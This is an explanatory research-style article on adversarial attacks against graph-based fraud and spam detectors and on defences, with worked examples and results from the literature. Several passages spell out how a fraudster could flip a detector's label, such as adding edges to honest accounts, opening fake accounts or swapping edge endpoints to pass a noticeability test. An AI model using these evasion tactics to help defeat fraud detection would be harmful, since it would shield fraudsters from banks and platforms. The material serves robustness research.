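# Adversarial Attacks on Relational and Graph-Based Models, and Defences Against Them

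## How relational models use connections between objects

A relational model classifies an object partly by the objects connected to it. It may infer the topic of a web page from the pages that link to it, or rate a bank account by the accounts that send it money. Such models are often used to identify people who want to avoid being identified, such as web spammers and auction fraudsters. An adversarial attack is a deliberate change to a model's data that makes the model predict wrongly. In a relational model, the attacker can alter an object's connections and neighbours as well as the object itself, or create new objects and attach them.

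Researchers describe such data as a graph. A node is an object, an edge is a connection between two objects, and an attribute is a recorded property of an object, such as the age of an account or a word on a page.

### A fraud detector with and without edges

Suppose a bank wants to find fraudulent accounts. The simplest detector is an independent classifier, which labels each account using only that account's own attributes. It multiplies each attribute by a learned weight, adds up the results and flags the account if the total passes a threshold. A new account that behaves like an ordinary customer's will get a low score, even if all its money comes from three accounts the bank has already closed for fraud. The classifier misses this connection because it appears in the payment records, not in the account's own attributes.

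A relational detector can use connections between objects because connected objects often share a label, a tendency called homophily. The survey chapter *Collective Classification of Network Data* distinguishes homophily in the narrow sense, where similar objects form edges, from social influence, where connected objects become more alike. A classifier benefits in both cases. If 80% of edges join accounts with the same label, and fraudulent and legitimate accounts are equally common, each neighbour known to be fraudulent multiplies the odds that an account is fraudulent by four (0.8 divided by 0.2). Three such neighbours multiply the odds by 64 if they count as independent evidence. If only 50% of edges join accounts with the same label, the factor is one and the edges carry no information about the label.

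Connections between objects improved fraud detection in two recent studies. *Spatio-Temporal Directed Graph Learning for Account Takeover Fraud Detection* (2025) compared graph-based models with the model then in production at the bank Capital One, an ensemble of decision trees built with XGBoost. The data covered tens of millions of sessions, with eight months for training and a later five months for testing. Most of the improvement came from the graph and from past fraud labels, which the researchers delayed to match what the bank would have known at the time. More elaborate models without the graph had only matched XGBoost. The paper withholds descriptive statistics for confidentiality, so outsiders cannot easily judge how well the result applies elsewhere. *A Systematic Evaluation Protocol of Graph-Derived Signals for Tabular Machine Learning* (2026) added graph signals to a detector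 that otherwise used only transaction features. Most kinds of signal raised the average F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of fraud caught. Signals of closeness and shared community consistently did better than purely structural ones, as expected under homophily.

In some frauds, the linked objects have different labels. *Adversarial Statistical Relational AI*, a talk by Lowd on relational models under attack, reproduces an online auction graph that Chau, Pandit and Faloutsos studied. The edges that reveal fraud in this graph connect fraudsters to a separate group of accomplices, so a model that rewards only matching labels would get those edges wrong.

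### Associative Markov networks and Markov logic

A Markov network gives every possible joint labelling of the nodes a score and turns the scores into probabilities. *Discriminative Probabilistic Models for Relational Data* (Taskar, Abbeel and Koller, 2002) points out that logistic regression, a standard weighted-sum classifier, is the simplest conditional Markov network. The independent fraud detector is therefore already close to a Markov network, but it has no term that ties one account's label to another's.

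An associative Markov network (AMN) adds such terms and lets them favour agreement only. Taskar, Chatalbashev and Koller (2004), in *Learning Associative Markov Networks*, describe the resulting pattern of reasoning as "guilt by association". Torkamani (2013), in *Convex Adversarial Collective Classification*, writes the score of a simple AMN as

$$h(w,x,y)=\sum_{i,j,k} w^k_j\,x_{ij}\,y^k_i \;+\; \sum_{(i,i')\in E,\;k} w^k_e\,y^k_i\,y^k_{i'}, \qquad w^k_e\ge 0.$$

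Here $x_{ij}$ is attribute $j$ of node $i$, and $y^k_i$ equals 1 if node $i$ has label $k$ and 0 otherwise. The node terms in the left-hand sum measure how well each node's attributes fit its label. The right-hand sum runs over the set of edges $E$ and adds a reward $w^k_e$ for each edge whose endpoints both have label $k$. An edge whose endpoints have different labels adds nothing. The probability of a labelling is $\exp(h)$ divided by $Z(x)$, the sum of $\exp(h)$ over all labellings.

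An attacker can change an account's predicted label by removing a single edge. In a small example, an account's own attributes add 1.0 to the score for "honest", and each of its edges to two known fraudsters adds 0.8 to the score for "fraud". The model labels the account "fraud", since 1.6 is greater than 1.0. If the account holder removes one of those edges, "fraud" scores only 0.8 and the model labels the account "honest", even though its attributes haven't changed. When the neighbours' labels are also uncertain, the model can label connected nodes jointly, which is called collective classification. Removing the edge can then change the neighbours' labels too, because the account's new label affects their scores.

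A Markov logic network (MLN) is a more general way to write such models. It consists of first-order logical formulas with a weight on each. Torkamani gives three formulas that suffice for collective classification:

| Formula | What it expresses |
|---|---|
| Label(o) = k | How common label k is before any evidence |
| Attribute_j(o) ⇒ Label(o) = k | How strongly attribute j points to label k |
| Link(o, o′) ∧ Label(o) = k ⇒ Label(o′) = k | How strongly label k carries over an edge |

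Each formula is a template. Replacing o and o′ with particular objects gives its groundings, which all share the formula's weight. The probability of a complete state of affairs $X$ is proportional to $\exp(\sum_i w_i n_i(X))$, where $n_i(X)$ is the number of groundings of formula $i$ that hold in $X$. A larger weight makes violations less probable, and an infinite weight makes the formula a strict rule. With non-negative weights on the link formula, this MLN is the AMN above. Other MLNs can contain formulas about three or more objects, or formulas that favour disagreement, but these require more computation.

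Bayesian networks, another family of probabilistic models, use directed edges that form no cycles. Each variable has a probability distribution that depends on its parents, the variables with edges pointing to it. Multiplying these distributions gives the joint probability of all the variables.

### Finding the best joint labelling

MAP (maximum a posteriori) inference finds the most probable joint labelling given the evidence. Since $Z(x)$ is the same for every labelling, this means maximising the score $h$. Trying every labelling is infeasible even for 100 accounts with two possible labels each, because there are $2^{100}$ combinations, or about $10^{30}$.

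For an AMN with two labels, an efficient exact method finds the best labelling by treating the problem as a minimum cut. The graph can be pictured as a network of pipes with two terminals, "fraud" and "honest". Each account has a pipe to each terminal, with a capacity equal to the account's node score for that label. (Adding a constant to both of an account's scores keeps the capacities non-negative without changing which labelling is best.) Another pipe joins each pair of connected accounts. In the simplest case, where the reward for agreeing is the same for both labels, the capacity of this pipe is that reward. A cut removes pipes until nothing can flow between the terminals. An account that stays on the fraud side loses its pipe to "honest", and with it the score for that label. Two connected accounts on opposite sides lose the reward for agreeing. The total capacity cut therefore equals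 the score lost, so the smallest cut gives the best labelling. Standard algorithms find it in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows as a fixed power of the graph's size.

The construction depends on both restrictions. An edge that rewards disagreement, like those between fraudsters and accomplices, would need a pipe of negative capacity. With three or more labels, two terminals are not enough, and Zhou and Vorobeychik (2020) note in *Robust Collective Classification against Structural Attacks* that polynomial-time inference in AMNs is then only approximate. For Markov networks in general, MAP inference is NP-hard, so no known method is both exact and fast in every case. Torkamani's convex adversarial collective classification, a defence that trains an AMN against the worst permitted change of attributes, also relies on having two labels for its exactness.

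Belief propagation instead estimates the probability of each label at each node. Every node sends each neighbour a message that scores the neighbour's possible labels. To compute it, the node combines its own evidence with the messages from all its *other* neighbours, then applies a table of how compatible each pair of labels is across the edge. The table can favour different labels on neighbouring nodes, so the method can also handle accomplices. The nodes repeat the exchange until the messages settle, and each node then multiplies its own evidence by its incoming messages.

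On a tree, a graph without cycles, the resulting probabilities are exact. In a graph with cycles, a message can return to the node where it started and be counted again as new evidence. Practitioners still use the procedure on such graphs, where it is called loopy belief propagation, but it is not guaranteed to converge to the right answer. A linearised variant replaces the products with sums to simplify the calculation.

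### Graph neural networks

A graph neural network (GNN) computes a list of numbers for each node, its representation, by combining the representations of its neighbours over several layers. Wang, Dong and colleagues (2024), in *Safety in Graph Machine Learning*, describe a layer as two operations: aggregate the neighbours' representations, then update the node's own. The graph convolutional network (GCN) of Kipf and Welling (2016), in *Semi-Supervised Classification with Graph Convolutional Networks*, is the version that attacks most often take as their example. For a node $i$, one layer computes

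$$h_i^{\text{new}}=\sigma\Big(\sum_{j\in N(i)\cup\{i\}}\frac{1}{\sqrt{\tilde d_i\,\tilde d_j}}\;h_j\,W\Big).$$

The sum covers the neighbours $N(i)$ and the node itself, because the model first adds an edge from every node to itself. The term $\tilde d_i$ is the number of edges at node $i$, including the added edge. The fraction makes the sum a normalised average, so that a node with many neighbours does not automatically get a large representation. The matrix $W$ holds the learned weights, and $\sigma$ is a non-linear function, commonly one that sets negative values to zero.

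The normalisation also gives more weight to the attributes of neighbours with fewer edges. If node $i$ has three neighbours, then $\tilde d_i=4$. A neighbour with no other edges has $\tilde d_j=2$ and gets a weight of about 0.35, while a neighbour with 99 edges gets 0.05. A new account with a single edge can therefore have about seven times the weight of a well-connected one.

In the first layer, each $h_j$ is the node's attributes. *Label Efficient Semi-Supervised Learning via Graph Filtering* (2019) describes the usual model, which stacks two layers and turns the output into a probability for each label. A prediction then depends on nodes up to two edges away, so an attacker who cannot modify an account or its neighbours may still change the prediction for that account by modifying its neighbours' neighbours.

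Kipf and Welling measured how much the averaging contributes. On three networks of research papers joined by citations, they compared the GCN with a similar neural network that used only each paper's own attributes. Accuracy rose from 55.1% to 81.5% on the Cora dataset, from 46.5% to 70.3% on Citeseer and from 71.4% to 79.0% on Pubmed, averaged over 100 runs. This setting favours models that use edges, because few of the papers have labels to train on. Even so, a model that gains 26 percentage points from edges on Cora could lose a good deal of accuracy if someone tampers with them.

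An associative Markov network uses edges to link the labels of connected nodes, so changing one node's label can directly change the best label for its neighbour. A standard graph convolutional network uses edges to mix the nodes' attributes, then predicts each node's label separately from the mixed attributes.

### Transductive and inductive learning

In transductive learning, the training graph already contains the unlabelled nodes that the model has to classify. For example, a bank might know the status of 500 accounts in its payment network and want labels for the rest. Kipf and Welling used the same setting for their citation networks. In inductive learning, the model trains on one graph and predicts on nodes or graphs it has not seen, such as accounts opened next month. In relational data, these new nodes are often not fully separate from the training graph, because new accounts form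 edges with old ones.

The distinction affects which attacks are realistic. In the transductive case, training uses the edges of an unlabelled account, so an attacker who changes them beforehand also influences the weights the model learns.

### From spam filters to connected targets

Research on attacks against classifiers grew out of security problems, especially spam filtering. In a small example from Lowd, a filter assigns "cheap" a weight of 1.0 and "mortgage" 1.5, and blocks any message that scores above 1.0. A message with both words scores 2.5. The spammer adds "Eugene" and "Oregon", words typical of the recipient's legitimate mail with weights of −1.0 each, which lowers the score to 0.5 and gets the message through. The filter's owner then retrains it with new weights that bring the score back to 2.5, and the spammer can respond by changing the message again.

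In this example, one message's words don't affect how another is classified. Lowd lists work from 2004 to 2011 that also assumed instances were independent. Spammers, however, were already exploiting links between pages. Torkamani recounts that when search engines began to rank pages by their incoming links, spammers posted comments on unrelated blogs with links back to their own sites. In 2013 Torkamani and Lowd combined the two lines of research in a method for collective classification under attack. Their method did not assume that labels were independent, but it considered only attackers who could change attributes, not edges.

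### Kinds of attack

*Adversarial Machine Learning*, a taxonomy from the US standards institute NIST (2025), classifies attacks by the stage of a model's life cycle at which they occur and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge.

An evasion attack changes the input of an already trained model. Vorobeychik (2023), in *The Many Faces of Adversarial Machine Learning*, states the attacker's problem as

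$$\min_{\delta:\;c(\delta)\le\epsilon}\; l\big(f(x+\delta;\theta),\,y_T\big),$$

where $\delta$ is the change to the input $x$, $c(\delta)$ its cost, $\epsilon$ the budget, $\theta$ the model's fixed parameters and $y_T$ the label the attacker wants. The loss $l$ measures how far the prediction is from that label. On a graph the input comprises all the nodes' attributes and all the edges, so $\delta$ may change the surroundings of a node and leave the node itself alone.

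A poisoning attack changes a model's training data, so the learned parameters depend on what the attacker changes. To evaluate a candidate change exactly, the attacker has to work out what the model would learn from the altered data. This puts one optimisation problem inside another and makes poisoning much harder to compute. Vorobeychik nevertheless considers poisoning the most meaningful threat in the transductive case, where a model learns from a partly labelled graph and then fills in the missing labels.

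The word "targeted" has two meanings. In Vorobeychik's usage, a targeted attack pushes a prediction towards a chosen label, while an untargeted one only tries to make it wrong. The two are equivalent when there are only two labels. Work on graphs commonly uses "targeted" for an attack on a chosen node. For example, the overview *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* (2026) contrasts flipping one node's prediction with lowering accuracy across the whole graph. A fraudster normally cares about one or a few accounts, but a saboteur may want the entire detector to fail, which requires a different attack and usually a larger budget.

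Terms for the attacker's knowledge are also unsettled. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* (2026) defines a white-box attacker as one with full access to the model's parameters and the labels, and a black-box attacker as one with neither. Its grey-box attacker uses the training data and labels to train a surrogate model, then develops the attack on the surrogate before trying it on the real model. However, *Target-Aware Interaction-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Black-Box Node Injection Attacks* (2026) classes attacks that use a surrogate as black-box. A claim that a model withstands black-box attacks is therefore hard to interpret without knowing whether the attacker had the training data.

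## What an attacker can change, and how to set the limits

A fraudster can attack a relational detector through other accounts as well as his own. *Adversarial Attacks on Neural Networks for Graph Data* (Zügner, Akbarnejad and Günnemann, 2018) distinguishes the target, whose prediction the attacker wants to change, from the attacker nodes, which the attacker can alter. In a direct attack, the target is the only attacker node. In an influencer attack, the attacker can alter only nodes other than the target, as when a fraudster hijacks a few accounts to change the prediction for one he does not control.

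*Budgeted Indirect Adversarial Attack on Graph-Based Anomaly Detection in Sensor Networks* (2025) tested an attack that perturbs a limited number of influential sensors around the target, so securing only the target sensor would not have helped. Across three datasets, the attack lowered the detector's F1 score by 36% to 50% on average.

The attacker has a very large number of discrete choices. A graph of 1,000 nodes has 499,500 pairs of nodes, and the attacker can add or delete an edge between each pair, so there are about 2.6 × 10²⁶ ways to choose five changes. Attacks on images usually change every pixel slightly in the direction that increases the model's error, but an edge is either present or absent, so it can't be changed slightly. Attacks on graphs therefore rely on approximate searches, and a model that withstands one may still fail against changes the search didn't try. Only a robustness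 certificate, a proof covering every attack within the budget, rules this out.

A single change can also affect many predictions, and the model itself if it is trained on the altered graph. For example, *BinarizedAttack* (Zhu, Lai and colleagues, 2021) attacks a detector called OddBall. For each node, OddBall counts the nodes and edges in the small graph formed by that node and its neighbours. It then fits a line that predicts the logarithm of the edge count from the logarithm of the node count, and flags nodes that lie far from the line. Adding one edge changes the counts for several nodes and also shifts the line against which OddBall measures every node.

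Edges can also protect a prediction. Zügner and colleagues point out that a relational model bases each prediction on several objects, so a change to one object might matter less. In their experiments, an attacker who could change the target directly still caused a wrong prediction for almost every target. Attacks through other nodes succeeded less often. A graph small enough to work through by hand shows how edges can both protect a prediction and expose it.

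### An example with six accounts

Suppose a bank uses an AMN in which each account has a score that counts only if the model labels the account "fraud". Each edge adds 1 if the two accounts it connects have the same label. Account T scores 0.5, accounts F1 and F2 score 2 each, and accounts H1, H2 and H3 score −2 each. The only edges connect T to F1, F2 and H1.

If the model labels T, F1 and F2 "fraud" and the rest "honest", the total is 0.5 + 2 + 2 for the nodes plus 2 for the agreeing edges, or 6.5. If it labels T "honest" and keeps the other labels the same, the total is 4 for the nodes plus 1 for the edge to H1, or 5. The model therefore labels T "fraud" by a margin of 1.5.

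Without the edges, T's owner could escape by lowering T's own score by slightly more than 0.5, perhaps by making its transactions look more ordinary. With the edges, the score has to fall by more than 1.5, so the neighbours have tripled the change required. But the owner now has other options:

| Change | Best total with T "fraud" | Best total with T "honest" |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6.5 | 5.0 |
| Lower T's score by 1.6 | 4.9 | 5.0 |
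| Delete T–F1 and add T–H2 | 5.5 | 6.0 |
| Connect two new accounts, each scoring −2, to T | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| Lower F1's score by 2.6 | 3.9 | 4.0 |
| Add F1–H1, F1–H2 and F1–H3 | 6.5 | 7.0 |

Every change in the table makes the model label T "honest", but only one alters T's attributes. The last two alter neither T's attributes nor its edges. They make "honest" the best label for F1, which in turn changes T's label, so the attacker gets two wrong predictions by altering one account.

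Combining changes takes even less effort. After the owner deletes T–F1, the margin is 0.5, and T's own score has to fall no further than it would have to without any edges.

Stronger edges make T harder to flip through its own attributes but easier to flip through its edges. If each agreeing edge added only 0.25, the margin would be 0.75, so a smaller change to T's attributes would flip it, but the owner would need four edge changes instead of two. Stronger edges also help only when the neighbours point to the correct label. A fraudster with T's attributes and edges to H1, H2 and F1 would be classified as honest without any attack.

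### Writing a threat model

A threat model sets out what the attacker wants, knows and can do. Wang and Gong (2019), in *Attacking Graph-based Classification via Manipulating the Graph Structure*, give a scheme that suits relational detectors. The attacker owns some fraudulent nodes and wants the detector to miss a chosen set of them.

Wang and Gong classify an attacker's knowledge by whether the attacker knows the model's parameters, whether they know the training labels, and whether they see the whole graph or only part of it. This gives eight cases and avoids the ambiguity of "black-box". An insider might know everything. An outsider on a social network knows their own accounts and the edges between them, and can collect part of the rest of the graph with a web crawler.

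The attacker can add and delete edges, each at a cost. Let $B_{uv}$ equal 1 if the attacker changes the pair of nodes $u$ and $v$, and 0 otherwise, and let $C_{uv}$ be the cost of that change. The attacker's problem is

$$\min_{B}\sum_{u<v}B_{uv}C_{uv}\quad\text{subject to}\quad \text{the detector misses every target},\quad \sum_v B_{uv}\le K\ \text{for every } u.$$

The limit $K$ caps the changes at any one node, much as a social network may cap a user's number of friends.

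Wang and Gong compared three sets of costs for changing an edge. In the first, every change cost 1. In the second, they drew each cost at random between 1 and 10. The third, which came closest to a real fraudster's position, set the cost at 1 for an edge between two fraudulent accounts, 10 for an edge to a normal account the attacker had compromised, and 100 for an edge to any other normal account. They attacked a detector based on linearised belief propagation, with 100 randomly chosen targets and at most 20 changes per target. The detector had caught all the targets before the attack.

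| Graph | Average edges per node | Missed, equal costs | Missed, random costs | Missed, costs of 1, 10 and 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facebook | 44 | 78% | 66% | 60% |
| Enron email | 11 | 100% | 96% | 89% |
| Epinions reviews | 21 | 98% | 94% | 92% |
| Twitter | 25 | 85% | 85% | 82% |

Realistic costs made the attack less effective, but the detector still missed most of the targets. One reason is that the attacker had no limit on total cost, which rose on the Facebook graph from 1,960 with equal costs to 19,342 with the third set. Wang and Gong say their cost values only simulate different situations, so someone assessing a real detector should estimate the costs afresh and limit the attacker's total cost.

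Researchers disagree about how freely an attacker can change edges. Zhu and colleagues argue that attacks on edges are unusually practical, because a changed edge always corresponds to a change in an actual connection, whereas an altered list of malware attributes may not match any working program. *Graph Neural Networks Applications Across Domains* cautions that a real adversary may not be free to rewrite arbitrary edges, as many attacks assume. Both points can hold. Creating a possible edge may require another person's consent, and an account holder can make new payments but usually cannot delete old ones.

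The attacker may also falsify the record without changing the actual connections. In the threat model of Zhu and colleagues, the defender builds the graph by asking whether each pair of nodes is connected, and the attacker intercepts the answers. Such an attacker can add or delete any edge, including edges between strangers. This is a sensible worst case for a network assembled from surveys or field measurements, but it assumes far more power than an ordinary bank customer has.

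For the owner of account T, a threat model might look like this:

| Item | Assumption |
|---|---|
| Goal | Make the model label T "honest" |
| Knowledge of parameters | None |
| Knowledge of training labels | Knows that the bank closed F1 and F2 for fraud |
| Knowledge of the graph | Sees only T's own payments |
| Permitted changes | Can open accounts and create new edges, but cannot delete past payments |
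| Cost per edge | 1 to the owner's other accounts, 100 to a stranger's account |
| Budget | At most five new edges at T, and a total cost of 50 |

These assumptions rule out deleting T–F1. Adding T–H2 and T–H3 would change the label but would cost 200, which exceeds the budget. Connecting two new accounts with honest-looking attributes costs only 2, not counting the cost of opening them. A defender who believed this threat model would worry more about new accounts than about edges to strangers.

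### How fraudulent accounts connect in practice

The Twitter graph in Wang and Gong's experiments contains real fraudulent accounts, identified by Twitter's own suspensions. It has 21 million users and 265 million edges, where an edge means that two users follow each other. About 18 million edges join a fraudulent user to a normal one. The 145,183 suspended accounts therefore have an average of about 124 edges each to normal users, while the average user in the graph has 25 edges in total.

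Fraudulent accounts on Twitter therefore obtained many edges that required a normal user to follow them back. Setting the cost of such an edge at 100 times that of an edge between two fraudulent accounts may be too high for this kind of platform. But the data do not show why the accounts made these connections. Some may have wanted to look legitimate, and others may have wanted an audience for spam. Counting only suspended accounts as fraudulent also misses those Twitter failed to catch, which may have connected differently.

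The blog spam that Torkamani recounts was more clearly meant to raise the spammers' search rankings. The spammers could create these edges easily because they didn't need the blog owners' agreement.

### Global and per-node budgets

A global budget limits the total number of changes in the graph. OddBall's attacker, for example, can add or delete at most $B$ edges anywhere. Researchers often set this budget as a small percentage of all edges, which may still allow many changes. Gosch, Sturm and colleagues (2023), in *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning*, give the example of the Cora citation graph, where 5% of the 5,278 edges allows 263 changes. The average paper in Cora has 3.9 edges, so an attacker could remove every edge from about 67 average papers.

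A per-node budget prevents this concentration. It suits an attack on a single account, while a global budget suits an attack on accuracy across the graph. An attack on many targets should be subject to both limits, since a per-node limit of 20 changes would by itself allow 2,000 changes across 100 nodes.

A fixed per-node budget allows a larger relative change to a node with few edges than to one with many. Wang and Gong's limit of 20 is less than half the average number of edges per node in their Facebook graph but almost twice the average in Enron. They attribute Facebook's greater resistance to its density. This fits their results for randomly chosen targets, but not those for a connected group of targets with all costs equal, where the detector missed 94% of the targets on Facebook and 88% on the sparser Twitter graph.

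Zügner and colleagues instead let the budget grow with the target's degree, its number of edges, because nodes with many edges are harder to attack. Their attack, Nettack, may make two more changes than the target has edges. For account T this means five changes, enough to replace both fraudulent neighbours with honest ones and have one left over. A result at this budget is weak evidence about an attacker who can make only one or two changes. *Adversarial Graph Neural Network Benchmarks* addresses this by reporting each attack at every budget from one to five changes.

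### The degree-distribution test

We cannot judge from the number of changes alone whether anyone would notice them. People cannot compare a large graph with an altered copy by eye, as they can with an image. Zügner and colleagues therefore require the attack to preserve the graph's degree distribution, which is the number of nodes with one edge, two edges and so on. In many real networks this distribution roughly follows a power law, where the share of nodes with degree $d$ is proportional to $d^{-\alpha}$.

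The test first estimates $\alpha$ from the degrees in a graph:

$$\alpha \approx 1+n\left[\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\frac{d_i}{d_{\min}-\tfrac12}\right]^{-1}.$$

Here $d_{\min}$ is the smallest degree included in the test, and $n$ is the number of nodes with at least that degree. The test makes this estimate for the original degrees $D_0$, the altered degrees $D_1$ and the two sets combined. It then calculates

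$$\Lambda = 2\big[\,l(D_0)+l(D_1)-l(D_0\cup D_1)\,\big],$$

where $l$ is the log-likelihood of a set of degrees under its own fitted power law. If one power law fits both graphs as well as two separate ones do, $\Lambda$ is close to zero.

Nettack accepts a change only if $\Lambda$ stays below about 0.004. This threshold is very strict, because two samples drawn from the same power law would exceed it 95% of the time. A second test, for attributes, lets the attacker add a word to a paper in a citation graph only if that word has appeared often enough alongside the paper's existing words. Nettack still succeeded under both restrictions. Without the attribute test, it often chose words that would look out of place, such as "chemical" in papers on probabilistic models.

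The degree test limits changes to node degrees but not to which nodes the edges join. Gosch and colleagues show how to get around it by swapping the endpoints of two edges. Suppose the six-account graph also had an edge H2–H3. The attacker replaces T–F1 and H2–H3 with T–H2 and F1–H3. Every account keeps the same number of edges, so $\Lambda$ is zero, yet the model now labels T "honest" by 6 to 5.5. Repeated swaps could turn a graph where most edges join accounts with the same label into one where most join accounts with different labels, without changing any degrees.

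Statistics for the whole graph can also miss small attacks. *On Measuring Unnoticeability of Graph Adversarial Attacks* (2025) finds that existing measures can give scores near zero when the attacker changes only a small share of the edges, and that attackers can easily adapt to them. Changing two edges at one account, for example, will barely move any average over a large graph. The test also compares the altered graph with a clean one, which the defender may not have, so it works better as a restriction on simulated attackers than as an alarm in a deployed system.

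### Whether the true label has changed

An attack on an image usually leaves the correct label unchanged, since a slightly altered picture of a cat is still a picture of a cat. Changing the edges in a graph may change the correct label, because edges may be part of the reason an object has its label. If an attacker replaces all the citations in a paper on neural networks with citations to papers on theory, a model that changes its prediction may be responding correctly to the new evidence.

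Gosch and colleagues studied this problem in synthetic graphs, where they could calculate the right answer. They gave each of 1,000 nodes one of two labels at random and drew its attributes from a bell curve centred on the average for that label. Two nodes had a 0.63% chance of an edge if their labels were the same and a 0.15% chance if they were different, so the average numbers of both kinds of edge matched those in Cora. They then added a new node and used the known probabilities to find its most likely label. No classifier can be more accurate on average than this calculation, called the Bayes classifier.

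An attacker can mislead the Bayes classifier by deleting an edge to a node with the same label or adding one to a node with the other label. Gosch and colleagues prove that the two are equally effective in these graphs. With $p$ = 0.63% and $q$ = 0.15%, each such change divides the odds of the original label by

$$\frac{p\,(1-q)}{q\,(1-p)}\approx 4.2.$$

The odds start out finite and most nodes have few edges, so a few changes are often enough to make the other label more likely. The researchers tested this at several values of $K$, here the distance between the two labels' average attributes in standard deviations. A larger $K$ means that attributes reveal more about the label and edges matter less. For each budget, they connected the target to nodes with the other label and recorded how often its most likely label changed:

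| K | Best accuracy without edges | Best accuracy with edges | Label changes after 1 new edge | After 3 new edges | After degree + 2 new edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 50.8% | 89.7% | 14.3% | 58.5% | 100% |
| 1 | 68.4% | 91.7% | 9.1% | 46.8% | 99.4% |
| 2 | 83.4% | 94.7% | 4.4% | 28.8% | 80.5% |
| 3 | 92.6% | 97.4% | 1.9% | 14.3% | 51.7% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 99.8% | 0.2% | 1.7% | 9.1% |

The last column uses the same formula as Nettack's budget. At $K$ = 1, an attacker with this budget could change the most likely label of almost every node. A model that kept its original prediction under all these changes would pass a conventional robustness test but be wrong about the altered graphs.

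Gosch and colleagues call a model over-robust at a node if it agrees with the Bayes classifier on the original graph but keeps its prediction after a change that makes the other label more likely. In an adversarial example, by contrast, the most likely label stays the same and the model's prediction changes. A model that labels every account "honest" has no adversarial examples, because its predictions never change, but it can be highly over-robust.

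To measure the effect, the researchers counted how many edge changes a model withstood at each node, relative to the node's degree. They then calculated what share of this robustness lay beyond the point where the most likely label changed. For a graph convolutional network at $K$ = 0.5, with a budget equal to the node's degree, the share was 30.3% under a deliberately weak attack and 11.4% under Nettack. The weak attack connected the target to the nodes of the other label whose attributes were most similar to its own. Correcting for changed labels did not alter the ranking of models under strong attacks, but could alter it considerably under weak ones.

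Part of the problem is that a standard GNN does not use the known labels of a node's neighbours when it predicts that node's label. Gosch and colleagues added label propagation, which spreads known labels along the edges, to the network's output. This reduced the share from 30.3% to 20.9% without lowering accuracy on the unaltered test nodes. They also prove that accuracy and robustness need not conflict when classifying a newly added node. The proof requires that robustness exclude changes that alter the most likely label, and that the available models include the Bayes classifier. It is still unknown whether common GNNs can represent that classifier.

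Evidence from real graphs is less direct because nobody knows the exact probabilities that generated them. For the median paper with a single edge in a version of Cora, a weak attack had to make more than ten edge changes before a graph convolutional network changed its prediction. Gosch and colleagues suspect that the quarter of predictions that withstood the most changes are over-robust, but they cannot confirm this without knowing the correct label after each change.

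How much over-robustness matters depends on what determines the label. If a label describes a person's current community, new edges may change the true label. Over-robustness is also dangerous when a criminal takes over an honest account, since the detector may ignore the new connections that reveal the takeover. But an account opened to commit fraud remains fraudulent however many honest customers its owner pays. The Bayes classifier treats those payments as evidence of honesty because it assumes that edges arise as they did before the attack, and the fraudster has broken that assumption. For this kind of label, the bank wants a detector that keeps its prediction despite the new edges.

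## Training against altered attributes when labels are predicted jointly

A fraudster who can't change any edges can still make his own accounts look more ordinary. Convex adversarial collective classification (Torkamani and Lowd, 2013) looks for associative Markov network (AMN) weights that still favour the correct labels after the most damaging attribute changes within the attacker's budget. The trained model labels nodes as an ordinary AMN does. Adversarial training of graph neural networks follows a similar principle.

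### Training an AMN with a margin

The method builds on the procedure that Taskar, Chatalbashev and Koller devised for ordinary AMNs. Let $\hat x$ be the attributes in the training data and $\hat y$ the correct labels. The procedure looks for weights that score the correct labelling above every other labelling, with a wider margin over those that contain more errors:

$$\min_{w\ge 0,\;\xi}\ \tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2+C\xi\quad\text{subject to}\quad h(w,\hat x,\hat y)-h(w,\hat x,y)\ \ge\ \Delta(y,\hat y)-\xi\ \ \text{for every } y.$$

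Here $h$ is the AMN's score and $\Delta(y,\hat y)$ is the number of wrongly labelled nodes, so the correct labelling should score at least 10 higher than one with ten errors. The variable $\xi$ is the largest shortfall from these margins, and $C$ sets how heavily the shortfall counts. The term $\tfrac12\lVert w\rVert^2$ keeps the weights small. Without it, the procedure could widen the margins by scaling up all the weights.

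There are far too many labellings to list a constraint for each one. But $\xi$ only has to cover the worst case, so a single constraint is enough:

$$\xi\ \ge\ \max_{y}\big[\,h(w,\hat x,y)-h(w,\hat x,\hat y)+\Delta(y,\hat y)\,\big].$$

Finding the worst labelling is the same as MAP inference with 1 added to the score for each wrong label, and it can be done efficiently when there are two labels.

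### Adding the attacker

Suppose an attacker may flip up to $D$ binary attributes anywhere in the graph, which changes $\hat x$ to $x$. The constraint then has to cover the worst combination of altered attributes and wrong labels:

$$\xi\ \ge\ \max_{x,\,y}\big[\,h(w,x,y)-h(w,x,\hat y)+\Delta(y,\hat y)\,\big].$$

The correct labels remain $\hat y$, so the method assumes that no permitted change alters a node's true label.

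The score contains the product of an attribute $x_{ij}$ and a label variable $y_i^k$. This product is linear in the labels when the attributes are fixed, but it makes the problem non-linear once the attacker can choose both. Torkamani replaces each product with an auxiliary variable $z_{ij}^k$ that can be no larger than either factor. Because the weights are non-negative, maximising the score sets $z_{ij}^k$ to the smaller of the two factors, which equals their product when each is 0 or 1. A variable $y_{ii'}^k$ replaces the product of the two labels at the ends of an edge in the same way.

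If the variables may also take any value between 0 and 1, the attacker's problem becomes a linear program, a maximisation in which the objective and the constraints are all linear:

$$\begin{aligned}
\max_{x,y,z}\quad & \sum_{i,j,k}w_j^k\,(z_{ij}^k-\hat y_i^k\,x_{ij})+\sum_{(i,i')\in E,\;k}w_e^k\,y_{ii'}^k-\sum_{i,k}y_i^k\,\hat y_i^k\\
\text{subject to}\quad & \sum_{i,j}\,(x_{ij}+\hat x_{ij}-2x_{ij}\hat x_{ij})\le D,\qquad \sum_k y_i^k=1,\\
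& z_{ij}^k\le x_{ij},\quad z_{ij}^k\le y_i^k,\quad y_{ii'}^k\le y_i^k,\quad y_{ii'}^k\le y_{i'}^k .
\end{aligned}$$

The first sum in the objective measures how much better the altered attributes fit the wrong labelling than the correct one. The second adds the rewards for agreeing edges, and the third subtracts 1 for each node that keeps its correct label. The budget constraint counts changes, since $x+\hat x-2x\hat x$ equals 1 if an attribute has changed and 0 if it hasn't.

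### Turning two problems into one

Training now has one optimisation inside another, because each candidate set of weights has its own worst attack. Duality removes the inner problem. Every linear program that maximises something has a dual, which is a minimisation with the same optimal value. Each dual variable measures how much that value would change if one of the original constraints were loosened slightly. For example, the variable for the budget measures the extra damage the attacker could do with a slightly larger $D$.

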